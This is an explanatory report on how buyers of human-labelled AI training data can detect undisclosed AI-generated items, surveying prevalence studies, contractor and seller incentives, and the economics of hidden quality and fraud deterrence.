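# Checking Purchased Human Training Data for Undisclosed AI-Generated Content

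## What buyers of human data pay for, and how AI work gets into it

Human data is writing, labels, ratings or rankings that a seller presents as the work of people. AI developers buy it in bulk to train or test models. Workers, most of them contractors, produce it one item at a time, where an item is a single written answer, label or rating. The seller hands over items in batches called deliveries. Some deliveries contain items that an AI model produced without the buyer's knowledge. A buyer can look for these items by examining the data or by examining how people made it. How much a buyer can find from the data alone is an open question.

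The trade in human data is large. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up that recruits professionals for this work, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of more than $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, has seen its annualised revenue from AI training rise from $550 million to nearly $1 billion, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

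### What is sold, and why people still make it

The most familiar product is the example answer. A worker writes the reply that a good assistant should give to a prompt, and the developer trains a model to imitate it. Liu (2023), in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, describes one use in which testers provoke a harmful response from a model and an annotator writes an exemplary answer to the same question. A label is much smaller, a category that a worker attaches to a text or an image (toxic or not toxic, pedestrian or cyclist). Liu points out that a written answer is technically also a label, but its quality is harder to judge because it comes from a practically infinite set. Two workers can agree on the label for a text, but they will almost never write the same answer to a question.

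For a preference ranking, the worker reads two or more responses to one prompt and records which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Developers often reduce this rating to A or B before training, so several minutes of reading may produce only one bit of training data.

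A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or another model uses to score an answer. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing one to designing the bar exam. Developers use rubrics in training as well as in testing, because a rubric lets them reward a model on tasks that have no answer a computer can check, such as choosing artifacts for a museum exhibit. An AI-written rubric therefore does more damage than its share of the delivery suggests, because the developer applies its standard of quality to every answer scored with it.

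Developers still buy this data from people, although human work is far more expensive than a model's and accuracy is a poor reason to prefer it. By Lambert's figures, a single human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. In a test Liu cited in 2023, trained workers sorted reviews into positive and negative with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 93% for GPT-4. But Liu also cites a study in which ChatGPT beat crowd workers at simple text classification, and models have improved a great deal since.

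The better reason to pay for human data is that people and models make different kinds of mistakes. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is high in noise and low in bias, while synthetic (model-generated) data is the reverse. People err in different directions, so their errors partly cancel over thousands of items. A model tends to repeat the same errors, so buying more of its output does not help. Models also tend to prefer their own responses to those of other models, which is a problem when they are used as judges. Lambert concedes that nobody has properly studied whether human data gives finer control over a finished product, even though much of the industry treats it as a major technical advantage. Developers' spending is good evidence that they believe in this advantage, but weaker evidence that it exists. Even if the advantage is small, a buyer who pays at least a hundred times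 more for a human judgement has grounds to complain if a model produced it.

### From the buyer to the worker and back

An order starts when staff at a developer such as OpenAI or Google write detailed instructions for the data they want, but nobody at the company sees the work being done.

The seller, a company such as Mercor, Scale AI or Surge AI, finds the workers and sets the rules. How much of the work it can see depends on who runs the software the workers use. Often the seller runs it under another name. Scale AI owns the platforms Remotasks and Outlier, and Surge AI hires contractors through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, as Futurism reported. The company that runs the platform can see more of the work than any other company in the chain, because the task appears in its software and it can time the worker. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes an apparent inactivity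 timer on Remotasks that returns an unfinished task to the pool for someone else to claim. The same software could record typing and pasting. Records of typing, pasting, timing and screen activity are called process data. If the seller instead passes part of an order to an independent subcontractor, it may get back only the finished items, which puts it in the same position as the buyer.

Only the worker knows for certain how an item was made, and the worker may not be the person whose name and country the platform has on file. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports on a black market in European accounts for AI training. Workers may also not know whom they are working for. Privacy International recounts that labellers in Kenya who worked for Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it, and that their projects had code names like "Pillbox Bratwurst". A worker there who noticed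 colleagues pasting in chatbot answers would not have known which developer to tell.

Finished items may then pass through reviewers, who can also be contractors. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained an internal document that instructs reviewers on OpenAI projects in catching AI use. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern and never tell a worker what raised suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Signs include repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work that comes back very fast. A reviewer therefore sees the text and perhaps how long it took, but not what else was on the worker's screen. After review, the seller removes the items it wants to remove and sends the buyer the rest, along with any other information it chooses to include, which may be only an ID number for each worker.

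A dispute over Scale AI's work for Google illustrates how little of this an outsider can settle. According to documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.* and described in Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, workers flooded a Google project with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors were advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, a detector, which is software that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. (The document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers to use detectors, on the ground that they are unreliable.) Scale replied that it had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything went to customers. Both accounts could be true, since the documents concern what workers submitted and the reply concerns what the company shipped. Someone with only the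 shipped data would have to judge from the items themselves whether the filter had worked.

### The routes by which AI work enters

In the simplest case, a worker pastes the prompt into a chatbot and the reply into the task form, perhaps with a few words changed, usually to save time. One contractor who admitted using AI while helping to train OpenAI's models showed Cox what the contractor presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

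Copying a label leaves less evidence. The worker asks a model which of two responses is better and clicks the one it picked. That click looks like any other, and the delivery contains none of the model's prose for a detector to score.

In both cases the worker deceives the seller along with the buyer. A seller can also introduce the AI work itself, by generating drafts with a model, having workers correct or approve them, and selling the result as human writing. This is called post-editing, and it is harder to think about than pasting because people do spend time working on the text, and a record of their hours would look respectable. Neither Cox nor Landymore reports a seller doing this, but there is some evidence of how it would affect the data. In the labelling experiments of *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people who reviewed a language model's suggestions moved towards the model's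 labels, so their approval did not restore the independent judgement that a buyer of human labels pays for. An analyst who used the reviewed labels to measure how common a theme was could have reached a different conclusion, and a developer who used them as an answer key could have overrated the model under test.

The reviewers in that study also saved no time, which should make post-editing unattractive to a seller of subjective labels. Long written answers are a different case because typing them takes longer than clicking a label.

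A subcontractor may also use AI to fill a quota. Suppose it has promised 2,000 answers by Friday and has only 1,700 on Thursday night. It can generate the missing 300 and spread them over its workers' accounts. The worker IDs on those items would then point to people who never saw them.

### Where honest use ends

Plenty of AI-generated training data involves no deception. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers against a written list of principles, and a model then picks the better of two answers in place of a human rater. The developer knows that this data is AI-generated. A seller that labels its data as synthetic isn't deceiving anyone either.

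Bad human work is also a separate problem. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing ratings at random or deliberately picking the worst response. Such ratings are worthless or harmful, but a person made them, so a check for AI use should not flag them.

The difficulty starts with deciding which help to permit. Hardly any buyer would object to a spell-checker, because a worker who corrects a misspelt word has still written the answer. It is less clear whether workers may use machine translation or grammar tools that rewrite whole sentences. The document that Cox obtained bars reviewers from using either, and names Grammarly and AI translation. Mercor said in its statement to Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models "to complete projects", but workers could disagree about whether that covers a grammar tool.

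Broad definitions do not solve the buyer's problem. *The emergence of the term "authentic data" highlights a new problem*, an essay by someone who worked at the location-data company PlaceIQ, defines authentic data as data that no automated mechanism has generated or manipulated. Taken strictly, that excludes text corrected by a spell-checker. The essay's own example suggests that a strict definition would be hard to maintain. PlaceIQ's prospective clients used to ask for "raw" data, but they disagreed about what counted as raw, and a phone's operating system had already turned radio signals into an estimated position before anyone logged it.

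It seems more useful to ask what the buyer was paying for. If a physician writes an answer in Swahili and has a model translate it into English, a buyer who wanted medical judgement has received it, but a buyer who wanted samples of how people write English has not. Listing the allowed tools in the contract settles whether such a translation is permitted, which a ban on "AI" leaves unclear.

### The terms, in a worked example

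An invented order fixes the remaining terms. A developer buys 10,000 written answers at $10 each, $100,000 in all. Two hundred workers deliver 50 answers each. Four of them use a chatbot for everything, and the other 196 use no AI. The AI-made share, written α, is the fraction of items in a delivery that AI produced, wholly or in substance:

α = (4 × 50) / 10,000 = 200 / 10,000 = 2%

The developer has spent $2,000 on answers that it could have generated itself. The words "in substance" make α depend on which uses of AI the buyer accepts. If another 20 workers had written their answers in their own language and used a model to translate them, α would still be 2% for a buyer who accepts translation as help, but 12% for a buyer who does not.

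Suppose the developer now runs a detector over the delivery. The detector's true positive rate is the fraction of AI-made items it flags, and its false positive rate is the fraction of human-made items it flags. If it flags 180 of the 200 AI answers and 98 of the 9,800 human ones (these figures are also invented), the rates are 90% and 1%. The developer sees only the total of 278 flagged answers, not how many of them are AI-made, and it needs to get the two rates from another source before it can interpret that total.

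Testing the data covers anything a buyer can do with the delivery alone, such as running a detector, scoring the texts or comparing them with one another, and it needs nobody's permission. Inspecting the source means looking at process data, accounts and pay records and talking to the workers, which requires the seller's cooperation. A provenance record is information kept with an item about who made it, when, how and with what tools. It can arrive with the data, but a record written by the seller is, on its own, only the seller's word. Auditability means that the buyer or an independent party can check how each item was made by examining records and talking to people. The essay on “authentic data” is fairly pessimistic about testing. It predicts that sellers will have to document provenance convincingly, because whether a dataset is authentic will be "near impossible to discern objectively".

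The four workers are much easier to find if the delivery includes worker IDs, because the developer can then compare the 50 answers from each account for a shared style. Without the IDs, the developer has 10,000 ungrouped texts, 200 of which are AI-generated. If the platform kept process data, it may have much simpler evidence, such as a log showing that one account pasted each of its 50 long answers into the form all at once.

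## How often paid human work turns out to be AI-made

The best measurements of AI use in paid work come from academics who hire people online for small tasks and control the web page where they work. Their estimates range from under 10% to over 80%, depending on the platform, task and counting method. The public evidence on commercial training data consists of press reports and the sellers' replies to them.

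### The 2023 measurements

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate of AI use by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Around 1 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, the researchers paid workers $1 per summary to condense a medical research abstract into roughly 100 words. They reused the task from an experiment published in 2019, which gave them 128 summaries that people had written before chatbots were common. This time 44 workers submitted 48 summaries, and the researchers kept 46 after removing duplicates.

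The researchers trained their own detector because GPTZero, a widely known one, had identified only six of ten summaries they generated with ChatGPT. They trained it on the old human summaries and 320 written by ChatGPT, mostly from the same instructions the workers received. The detector correctly classified 99% of the texts held back from training. A script on the task page also recorded every keystroke, copy and paste. The detector did not use those records, so the researchers could check its results against them.

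The detector estimated the probability that AI had written each summary. It rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more than 50% likely to be AI-written, and 15 (33%) as more than 98% likely. The published range of 33 to 46% comes from these two cut-offs. The statistical uncertainty is wider, as the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together run from 20% to 61%.

The keystroke records broadly supported the detector's results. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, but many had copied phrases or whole passages from the abstract, so pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use. The researchers therefore measured how much text each summary shared with its abstract. Of the 13 that shared less than 10%, the detector had classed 10 as AI-written, as one would expect if the pasted text came from a chatbot. It classed all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting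 as human, but five is too few to show that it rarely flags human writing. A detector that wrongly flagged a third of human texts would still clear all five about one time in eight.

On 3 July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran a larger test, reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). They gave the same task to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, without saying whether they could use AI. Three methods of estimating overall AI use from the detector's scores gave 33%, 35% and 35%. The paper's summary rounds this to "around 30%", which also fits the 27.6% found in a comparable group three weeks later. Two of the six authors worked for Prolific, which had little to gain from a high figure.

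In that later group, the estimated rate of AI use varied with the method. The detector put it at 27.6%, but only 15.8% of the workers admitted to using AI. Strict signs, such as implausibly fast work or leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, caught 10.9%. Admissions were unreliable even where the evidence was strong. Across the whole experiment, which also tested ways of discouraging AI use, only 11 of the 31 workers caught by the strict signs said they had used it.

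Both teams chose summarising partly because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot. A worker could paste the instructions and the abstract into ChatGPT and get back something acceptable without reading either. The estimate of one third is therefore probably too high for work that the chatbots of 2023 did badly, and it is weak evidence about labels and ratings, where there is no prose to copy. Veselovsky and colleagues were unsure how far their result would generalise, but suspected that it would hold for any writing task whose instructions could be used as a prompt. Far more work fits that description now than in 2023, because current models can produce a plausible draft of most professional writing, so the choice of task is now a weaker reason to discount the estimate.

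### Later figures from online surveys

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of the Prolific participants they surveyed said they had used chatbots to help answer open-ended survey questions. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports that the survey had about 800 participants and that the researchers promised that admitting AI use would not affect anyone's eligibility for later studies. About a quarter said they sometimes used AI, and under a tenth said they used it very often.

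The 34% figure is the share of people who had ever used AI this way, while the 2023 estimates are shares of summaries, so it doesn't confirm them. If 34% of workers each used AI for one answer in five, the AI-made share of answers would be about 7%. The responses behind the 34% figure are also at least two years old.

Two studies from the summer of 2025 relied on records of typing and pasting. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* covers 928 Prolific participants. About 9% of them submitted answers that they appeared not to have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. Some of those answers may have come from another person rather than a chatbot.

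Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged participants who had copied the survey's text and pasted in outside text, who had pasted at least once per open-ended question, or who admitted to using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%). Both groups received the same pay and included only US participants with approval rates above 98%. Xu and Malkin could not independently confirm that any flagged answer was AI-written, and some of the Mechanical Turk accounts may have belonged to the same people, since 40.8% of participants there had closely related internet addresses. Even so, the gap is far too large to be chance, so a buyer can't assume that the rate for one pool of workers holds for another.

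AI use on Prolific may have fallen between 2023 and 2025, but these studies don't establish that. The estimates dropped from about a third to under a tenth, but the task and the method also changed. Giving an opinion about drones is easier than summarising a medical abstract, so workers had less reason to ask a chatbot for help. The method changed from classifying the text to looking for pastes, and in 2023 the stricter signs had already given 10.9% for a group that the detector put at 27.6%. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, still puts reported use at close to one third in text-heavy crowd work.

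### What researchers noticed in their own data

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those 100 had seen answers they believed AI had written.

This is a proportion of researchers, so it gives no AI-made share. Someone who found one suspicious answer among thousands counts the same as someone whose whole dataset was suspect. People who worry about the problem were probably more likely to respond, which would push the figure up. Undetected AI use would push it down, and there is a hint of that in the results, because 60% of those with more than five years' experience had seen AI-written answers. (Nine of the 155 also admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

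Most of the 44 relied on impressions. Twenty-eight mentioned a writing style that resembled AI's, and 19 mentioned answers that were too fluent or generic. Fourteen had noticed strong similarity between different workers' answers, and 14 had found formatting marks like those chatbots produce. Only five had used a detector. Nine had firmer evidence because workers told them they had used AI.

Unusually fast work was mentioned as a sign 28 times, as often as style, but it may be a poor one. The participants whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI spent a median of about ten minutes on the survey, compared with six for the others. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users finish early. A reviewer who looks only for speed could miss a worker who switches between the task and a chatbot.

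Researchers also differed in how they handled the suspect answers. Of the 44, 25 excluded them, 12 kept them with a label, 11 set them aside for separate analysis and 6 left them in without special treatment (respondents could give more than one answer). Seventeen rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and 13 took no action against anyone. Since 38 of the 100 experienced researchers had collected free text to train machine-learning models, some unmarked AI answers may well have ended up in training data.

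### Fully automated respondents

The evidence so far concerns people who get help from a chatbot. An AI agent can also complete a whole survey on its own, but evidence reported in April 2026 suggests that this is still rare. The preprint *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Automated checks flagged between 11% and 16% of respondents as agents on Mechanical Turk, and at most 1% on every other platform.

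Even the flagged answers may not have come from modern AI. Andrew Gordon, the lead author, told Retraction Watch that they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*). When his team ran three chatbots through the survey, they outperformed people on nearly all measures. He concluded that the flagged answers probably came from old-fashioned scripts.

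Gordon and another author work for Prolific, and a third once advised the company. Gordon was also one of the two Prolific employees on the 2023 study. The remaining authors are academics who said Prolific had not paid them. Prolific funded the work and built the detection tool, which made no mistakes in a trial on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI agents could pass as survey respondents, declined an invitation to collaborate. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said outsiders could not verify the results because the company had not given them access to the tool. Prolific has since used the findings in an open letter by its chief executive, Phelim Bradley.

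Another preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, reports much higher numbers. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests meant to separate people from agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may be careless humans, since people rushing through a survey at home are likely to make more mistakes than people sitting in front of a researcher. Both preprints, however, report few agents on some platforms.

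Even if Gordon's team is right, buyers of training data have only limited reason to feel reassured. The preprint also reports signs that people were using chatbots to improve their answers, particularly on open-ended or difficult questions, which are the ones most like paid training work.

### Commercial training work

In September 2026 Cox reported that contractors helping to train OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. He spoke to three people on these projects, which can involve more than ten thousand contractors, and two said that colleagues had been dismissed for it. One said that people used AI "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Contractors also posted examples in Slack channels and asked each other whether they were AI. One told Cox that "usually the answer is yes", but contractors posted only the examples that looked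 suspicious.

These accounts show that the problem exists on projects for a leading developer, but "tons" could mean 1% of the workforce or 20%. Reviewers may not use detectors, so the number of dismissals also depends on their judgement. Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, which replied that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Mercor did not say in that statement whether it also withdraws the items they had already submitted.

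Dismissal counts also exclude workers who hide their AI use well. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026) summarises a *New Scientist* investigation which found that many people paid to train advanced models use chatbots for their tasks. In interviews apparently from the same investigation, reposted by a forum user called Infrapink, one worker says she tells the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing and that "it's only the sloppiest of users that get caught." Another used AI on Outlier, one of Scale AI's platforms, and was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same. Anonymous interviews cannot show how common such cases are, but they are a reason to treat the number of workers caught as a minimum.

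The fullest account of a single project is Sam Blum's 2025 report in *Inc.* on Scale AI's work for Google. Scale was supposed to staff the programme, called Bulba Experts, with experts in the relevant fields. Landymore recounts that a former manager who reviewed contributors' work said nobody verified their degrees. The manager also said Scale's staffing team had once "dumped 800 spammers" into the group. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid, and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location.

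AI-generated text was only one of the kinds of spam in the internal documents, so even an exact count of the spam would not give the AI-made share. Scale cited its safeguards and also disputed the story, which its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, called "filled with so many inaccuracies, it's hard to keep track". In a passage quoted in *AI Management* (2025), a blog post, *Inc.* asked whether unqualified workers had "muddied" Google's data, but it did not claim to know what Google received.

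Buyers rarely discuss the quality of their deliveries in public. But Robert Sun, a founding engineer at the warehouse-robotics company Dexterity, told The Information that the labels had seemed almost AI-generated when the company hired Scale to label objects in images. Dexterity later moved to another supplier. Sun was describing an impression, and he may have meant only that the labels contained odd mistakes.

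### What remains after the seller's checks

The academic figures all describe work as people submitted it, before any seller had filtered it. Suppose that AI made a fraction p of the submissions, and that the seller removes a fraction c of the AI-made items and a fraction f of the human ones. The AI-made share of the delivery is then

α = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose p is 30%, close to the 2023 estimate for Prolific, and the seller wrongly removes 1% of human items. If its reviewers catch 90% of the AI-made items, α is 4.1%. If they catch half, α is 17.8%. With p at 8%, the Prolific figure from 2025, and the same 1% error rate, reviewers who catch half leave α at 4.2%, almost the same as for the seller with far more AI use and much better checks.

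The reporting on OpenAI's contractors and on Scale does not give p or c, and the academic studies did not follow any data through a commercial seller's review. A seller can count the items it removed, and it could estimate how many it missed by planting AI-written items among the submissions and seeing how many its reviewers catch. Neither Mercor nor Scale mentioned such a test in its reply.

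## Why workers and sellers cut corners

Buyers cannot watch the work they pay for. A worker who pastes in a chatbot's answer usually wants to save time. A seller that lets the answer through saves the cost of checking it, and a seller that uses a chatbot instead of a worker also saves the worker's pay.

### What the worker gains and risks

Suppose the seller in the invented order pays $6 for each accepted answer, and an honest answer takes 20 minutes. An honest worker then earns $18 an hour, while one who uses a chatbot to finish in two minutes earns $180. Hourly pay would remove that temptation, but it rewards slow work, and a seller finds it easier to count answers than to judge effort.

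Time limits add to the pressure to cut corners. Remotasks appeared to have a timer that returned unfinished tasks to the pool, so a careful worker who ran out of time could lose a task after doing most of it. Using a chatbot makes running out of time much less likely.

Workers risk more by cheating if they expect more work. Using a chatbot for all 50 answers saves 15 hours, which is worth $180 to a worker who values an hour at $12. If a seller who detects the AI use only withholds the $300 fee, cheating pays as long as the chance of detection is below 60% (180 / 300). But if the seller also closes the account, the worker loses future orders too. For a worker who had expected ten more, each worth $100 more than the time it would take, detection would cost $1,300, and cheating would pay only if the chance were below 14% (180 / 1,300). Dismissal is a weak threat to contractors who don't know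 whether the project will exist next week, because they have little future income to lose.

Workers may also have no reason to care about the result. Someone who knows a project only by a code name like "Pillbox Bratwurst" cannot tell whether a careless answer would hurt anyone.

### Whether pay itself is the problem

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, trace the problem to something more basic than weak penalties. (One of them, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, also worked on the 2023 measurements of AI use.) They argue that payment drives out whatever interest people had in the task. Once people see themselves as working for the money, they put in less voluntary effort. When quality falls, the platform raises rewards and tightens control, which reduces their interest further. Workers then look for the fastest way to finish, and may use a chatbot. Splitting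 work into tiny repeated tasks makes this worse, because people who see only fragments of the work lose sight of its purpose.

Their main experimental evidence is a 1973 study of preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. The experimenters promised some of them a reward for drawing, surprised others with one afterwards and gave the rest nothing. Once the rewards had stopped, the children promised one spent significantly less of their free time drawing than the other two groups did. Their drawings had also received slightly lower quality ratings.

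That evidence is only loosely relevant to paid data work. Few people compare chatbot answers for fun, so there may be little interest for pay to reduce. The larger effect also appeared after the rewards ended, whereas data workers normally stop when the pay does. Santy and colleagues point to Wikipedia and Reddit as places where unpaid contributors produce good material, but they choose their own subjects there. A developer that needs 10,000 answers about tax law by next month can't wait for volunteers. The paper also cites several studies to support the usual view that higher pay brings more effort and better work.

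A simpler explanation is that workers use chatbots because nobody stops them, in which case more checking would be enough. Xu and Malkin's comparison of Prolific and Mechanical Turk gives this some support. Suspected AI use was much higher on Mechanical Turk even though both groups received the same pay, so the pay for that task can't explain the difference. It could reflect how strictly each platform vets its workers, or how much an account is worth to its owner. Santy and colleagues could reply that Mechanical Turk is their main example of fragmented work, and that its workers had lost interest long before this survey. The platforms differ in too many ways for the comparison to rule that out.

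More checking may not catch chatbot use, because most quality checks look for careless work and a chatbot's work often isn't careless. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes the current system as an honour code supplemented by cumbersome expert review. Golden questions are ones the checker already knows the answers to, mixed in with the ordinary ones. They catch workers who click at random, but workers who copy from a strong model will usually answer them correctly.

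The same gap appears in a mathematical treatment of the problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a company that pays people to choose the better of two responses. A worker in the model either considers a pair carefully or flips a coin, and the company cannot see which. It checks n items and pays according to the results. The company would do best if it could observe quality directly. When pay rises in proportion to measured quality, the shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to

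1 / (I × n)

where I, the Fisher information, measures how much one check reveals about the worker's quality. Doubling the number of checks roughly halves the shortfall. A simple pass-or-fail bonus does worse, with a shortfall proportional to 1 / √(I × n × log n). Liu and colleagues conclude that checking and pay work best together, since a bonus is only as good as the measurement behind it.

But a chatbot's choices are mostly sensible and fairly consistent, so when a worker copies them, a check designed to expose random clicking reveals almost nothing about who made them. For detecting AI use, I is therefore close to zero, and a larger n barely helps. A bonus for high scores could even encourage workers to use a chatbot. More checking would suffice only if the checks could detect AI use itself, which usually means observing how the worker does the task.

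Santy and colleagues recommend less control over individual tasks and more attention to settings in which people want to take part. They oppose aggressive policing of AI use and favour games as a source of data. In the ESP Game, introduced in 2004, thousands of players labelled images for fun and produced millions of labels. However, Santy and colleagues know of no game-based data collection in machine learning that has lasted. An ordinary contract could still address some of their concerns. For example, a seller could pay workers for a set quantity of work rather than for each item, or give them whole tasks instead of fragments. There is little direct evidence that these changes would reduce chatbot use. The time a chatbot saves and the low risk of detection seem enough to explain most chatbot use, whatever effect pay has on motivation.

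### Quality that stays hidden after the sale

Buyers of human data know that sellers have more information than they do. This creates a problem that economists call moral hazard, or hidden effort. When one party pays for effort it cannot observe, the other is tempted to supply less. A seller of human data can cut back on two kinds of effort without the buyer seeing: having people write the answers and checking that they did.

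Buyers seem unlikely to discover whether humans produced their data just by using it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, are more optimistic and class data as an experience good, meaning that buyers learn its quality through use, as diners do with a restaurant meal. But a developer mixes data from many sources before training, and Liu and colleagues describe the finished model's performance as a delayed and noisy sign of any one worker's effort. If the model turns out slightly worse than hoped, the cause could be AI-written answers, poor human ones or a mistake in training. If it turns out well, the developer has even less reason to suspect anything.

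A credence good is a product or service whose quality the customer can't judge even after using it. Repairs and medical treatment are standard examples, because the customer may never learn whether the work was necessary. Human origin is a similar quality, since a buyer of training data may never find out whether a person produced it. In the market experiments reported in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), credence-goods markets with language models as experts were less efficient than all-human markets, except where an enforceable liability rule applied. Those experiments did not involve sellers who passed AI work off as human, so they only loosely support the idea that liability matters for training data too.

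Hidden quality also harms honest sellers. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how, using the market for used cars, where a lemon is a bad car that looks like a good one. In a simple example, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and owners will sell at any price at or above their car's quality. Buyers value each car at one and a half times its quality, so in principle every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides. But buyers cannot see a car's quality before they buy. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality up to 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who therefore won't pay 1. At any price p, the average quality is p/2 and the value to a buyer is 3p/4, which is always less than the price, so no cars are sold.

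Akerlof also applied the model to fraud and concluded that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market." Dishonesty therefore prevents honest trade, besides losing cheated buyers their money. One of his examples resembles a delivery with a small AI-made share. Traders in Indian bazaars added stones to rice that matched the grains in colour and shape, and households had to pick them out by hand.

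Suppose an honest seller of written answers spends $6 on each answer and $1 on reviewing it, so it must charge at least $7 to break even. A rival that generates half its answers with a model at $0.60 each, and reviews nothing, spends an average of $3.30. The rival can charge $5 an answer and still make a profit, while the honest seller would lose $2 on each answer at that price. A buyer who can't tell the two products apart has good reason to choose the cheaper one.

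Whether the whole market then collapses depends on how common the cheating is. Suppose a human answer is worth $12 to the buyer and an AI answer is worth $0.60, the cost of generating it. If a third of the answers are AI-made, the average answer is worth $8.20, which still covers an honest seller's cost of $7. The average falls below $7 only when the AI-made share passes about 44%.

The human data trade is growing quickly, so it has not collapsed the way Akerlof's car market does. One possible reason is that buyers can tell sellers apart to some extent, through past experience and their own tests. Akerlof expected merchants to profit from identifying and guaranteeing quality, and a company like Mercor offers roughly that service. Buyers may also not have noticed how much AI work they are getting, and the market's growth is consistent with either explanation.

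### Subcontractors and buyers who do not ask

Subcontracting makes the problem of hidden effort worse because each company in the chain keeps part of the price. Suppose the buyer pays $10 per answer, the seller pays a subcontractor $7, and that subcontractor pays another $5. If a human answer costs $6 to produce, the last company loses money on each one it delivers. It might hire cheaper workers and deliver lower-quality answers, or it might use a model. The original seller may not know about this, although it could have guessed from the price.

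The buyer could sometimes guess too, but not asking can be convenient for everyone involved in the purchase, even if it is bad for the model. A developer that pays $5 for an answer that takes a qualified person 20 minutes is paying $15 an hour before anyone else takes a cut. Asking how the seller can charge so little could lead to a higher price or a later delivery, and an unwelcome answer would raise questions about data the developer has already used for training. The employee who placed the order may have targets for volume and cost, but none for whether people wrote the data.

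Direct evidence that buyers knowingly accept AI-generated text is weak. An anonymous person who claims to have worked for several data sellers alleges that sellers commonly had low-paid workers correct chatbot text and sold it as human writing, and that clients knew. Nobody has verified this. The reporting on Mercor's contractors and on Scale AI concerns workers who broke the rules.

### When cheating pays

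The worker's calculation applies to the seller as well. Let G be the money the seller gains by cheating, d the probability that the buyer catches it, and L the loss to the seller if that happens. The seller keeps the gain either way, so its expected profit from cheating is G − d × L. Cheating pays when

G > d × L, or equivalently d < G / L

Suppose a human answer costs the seller $6 and an AI answer $0.60. Replacing 200 of the 10,000 answers gains

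G = 200 × ($6.00 − $0.60) = $1,080

The detection rate needed to deter the seller then depends almost entirely on the penalty.

| What the seller loses if caught | L | Cheating pays if d is below |
|---|---|---|
| It must redo the 200 answers with human workers | $1,200 | 90% |
| It refunds the 200 answers at $10 each | $2,000 | 54% |
| It refunds the whole order | $100,000 | about 1.1% |
| It refunds the order and loses ten more, each with a profit of $30,000 | $400,000 | about 0.3% |

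Redoing the work is hardly a penalty, because it costs the seller only what it should have spent in the first place. Almost any chance of escaping detection therefore makes cutting corners worthwhile. If the seller must give a full refund instead, even a small chance of detection is a serious threat.

Here, catching the seller means having enough proof to make the seller pay. If a buyer becomes suspicious half the time but can prove its case in only one in fifty of those instances, then d, the chance of catching the seller, is 1%. That is just low enough for cheating to be profitable even if a caught seller must give a full refund.

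A full refund also deters large substitutions less than small ones if the chance of detection stays the same. A seller who replaces 200 answers already risks the whole fee, so replacing the rest puts no more of this fee at risk. Replacing all 10,000 answers gains $54,000, which makes it profitable unless the chance of detection is at least 54%. In practice, a buyer is more likely to notice a delivery written entirely by AI, which reduces the incentive to replace everything.

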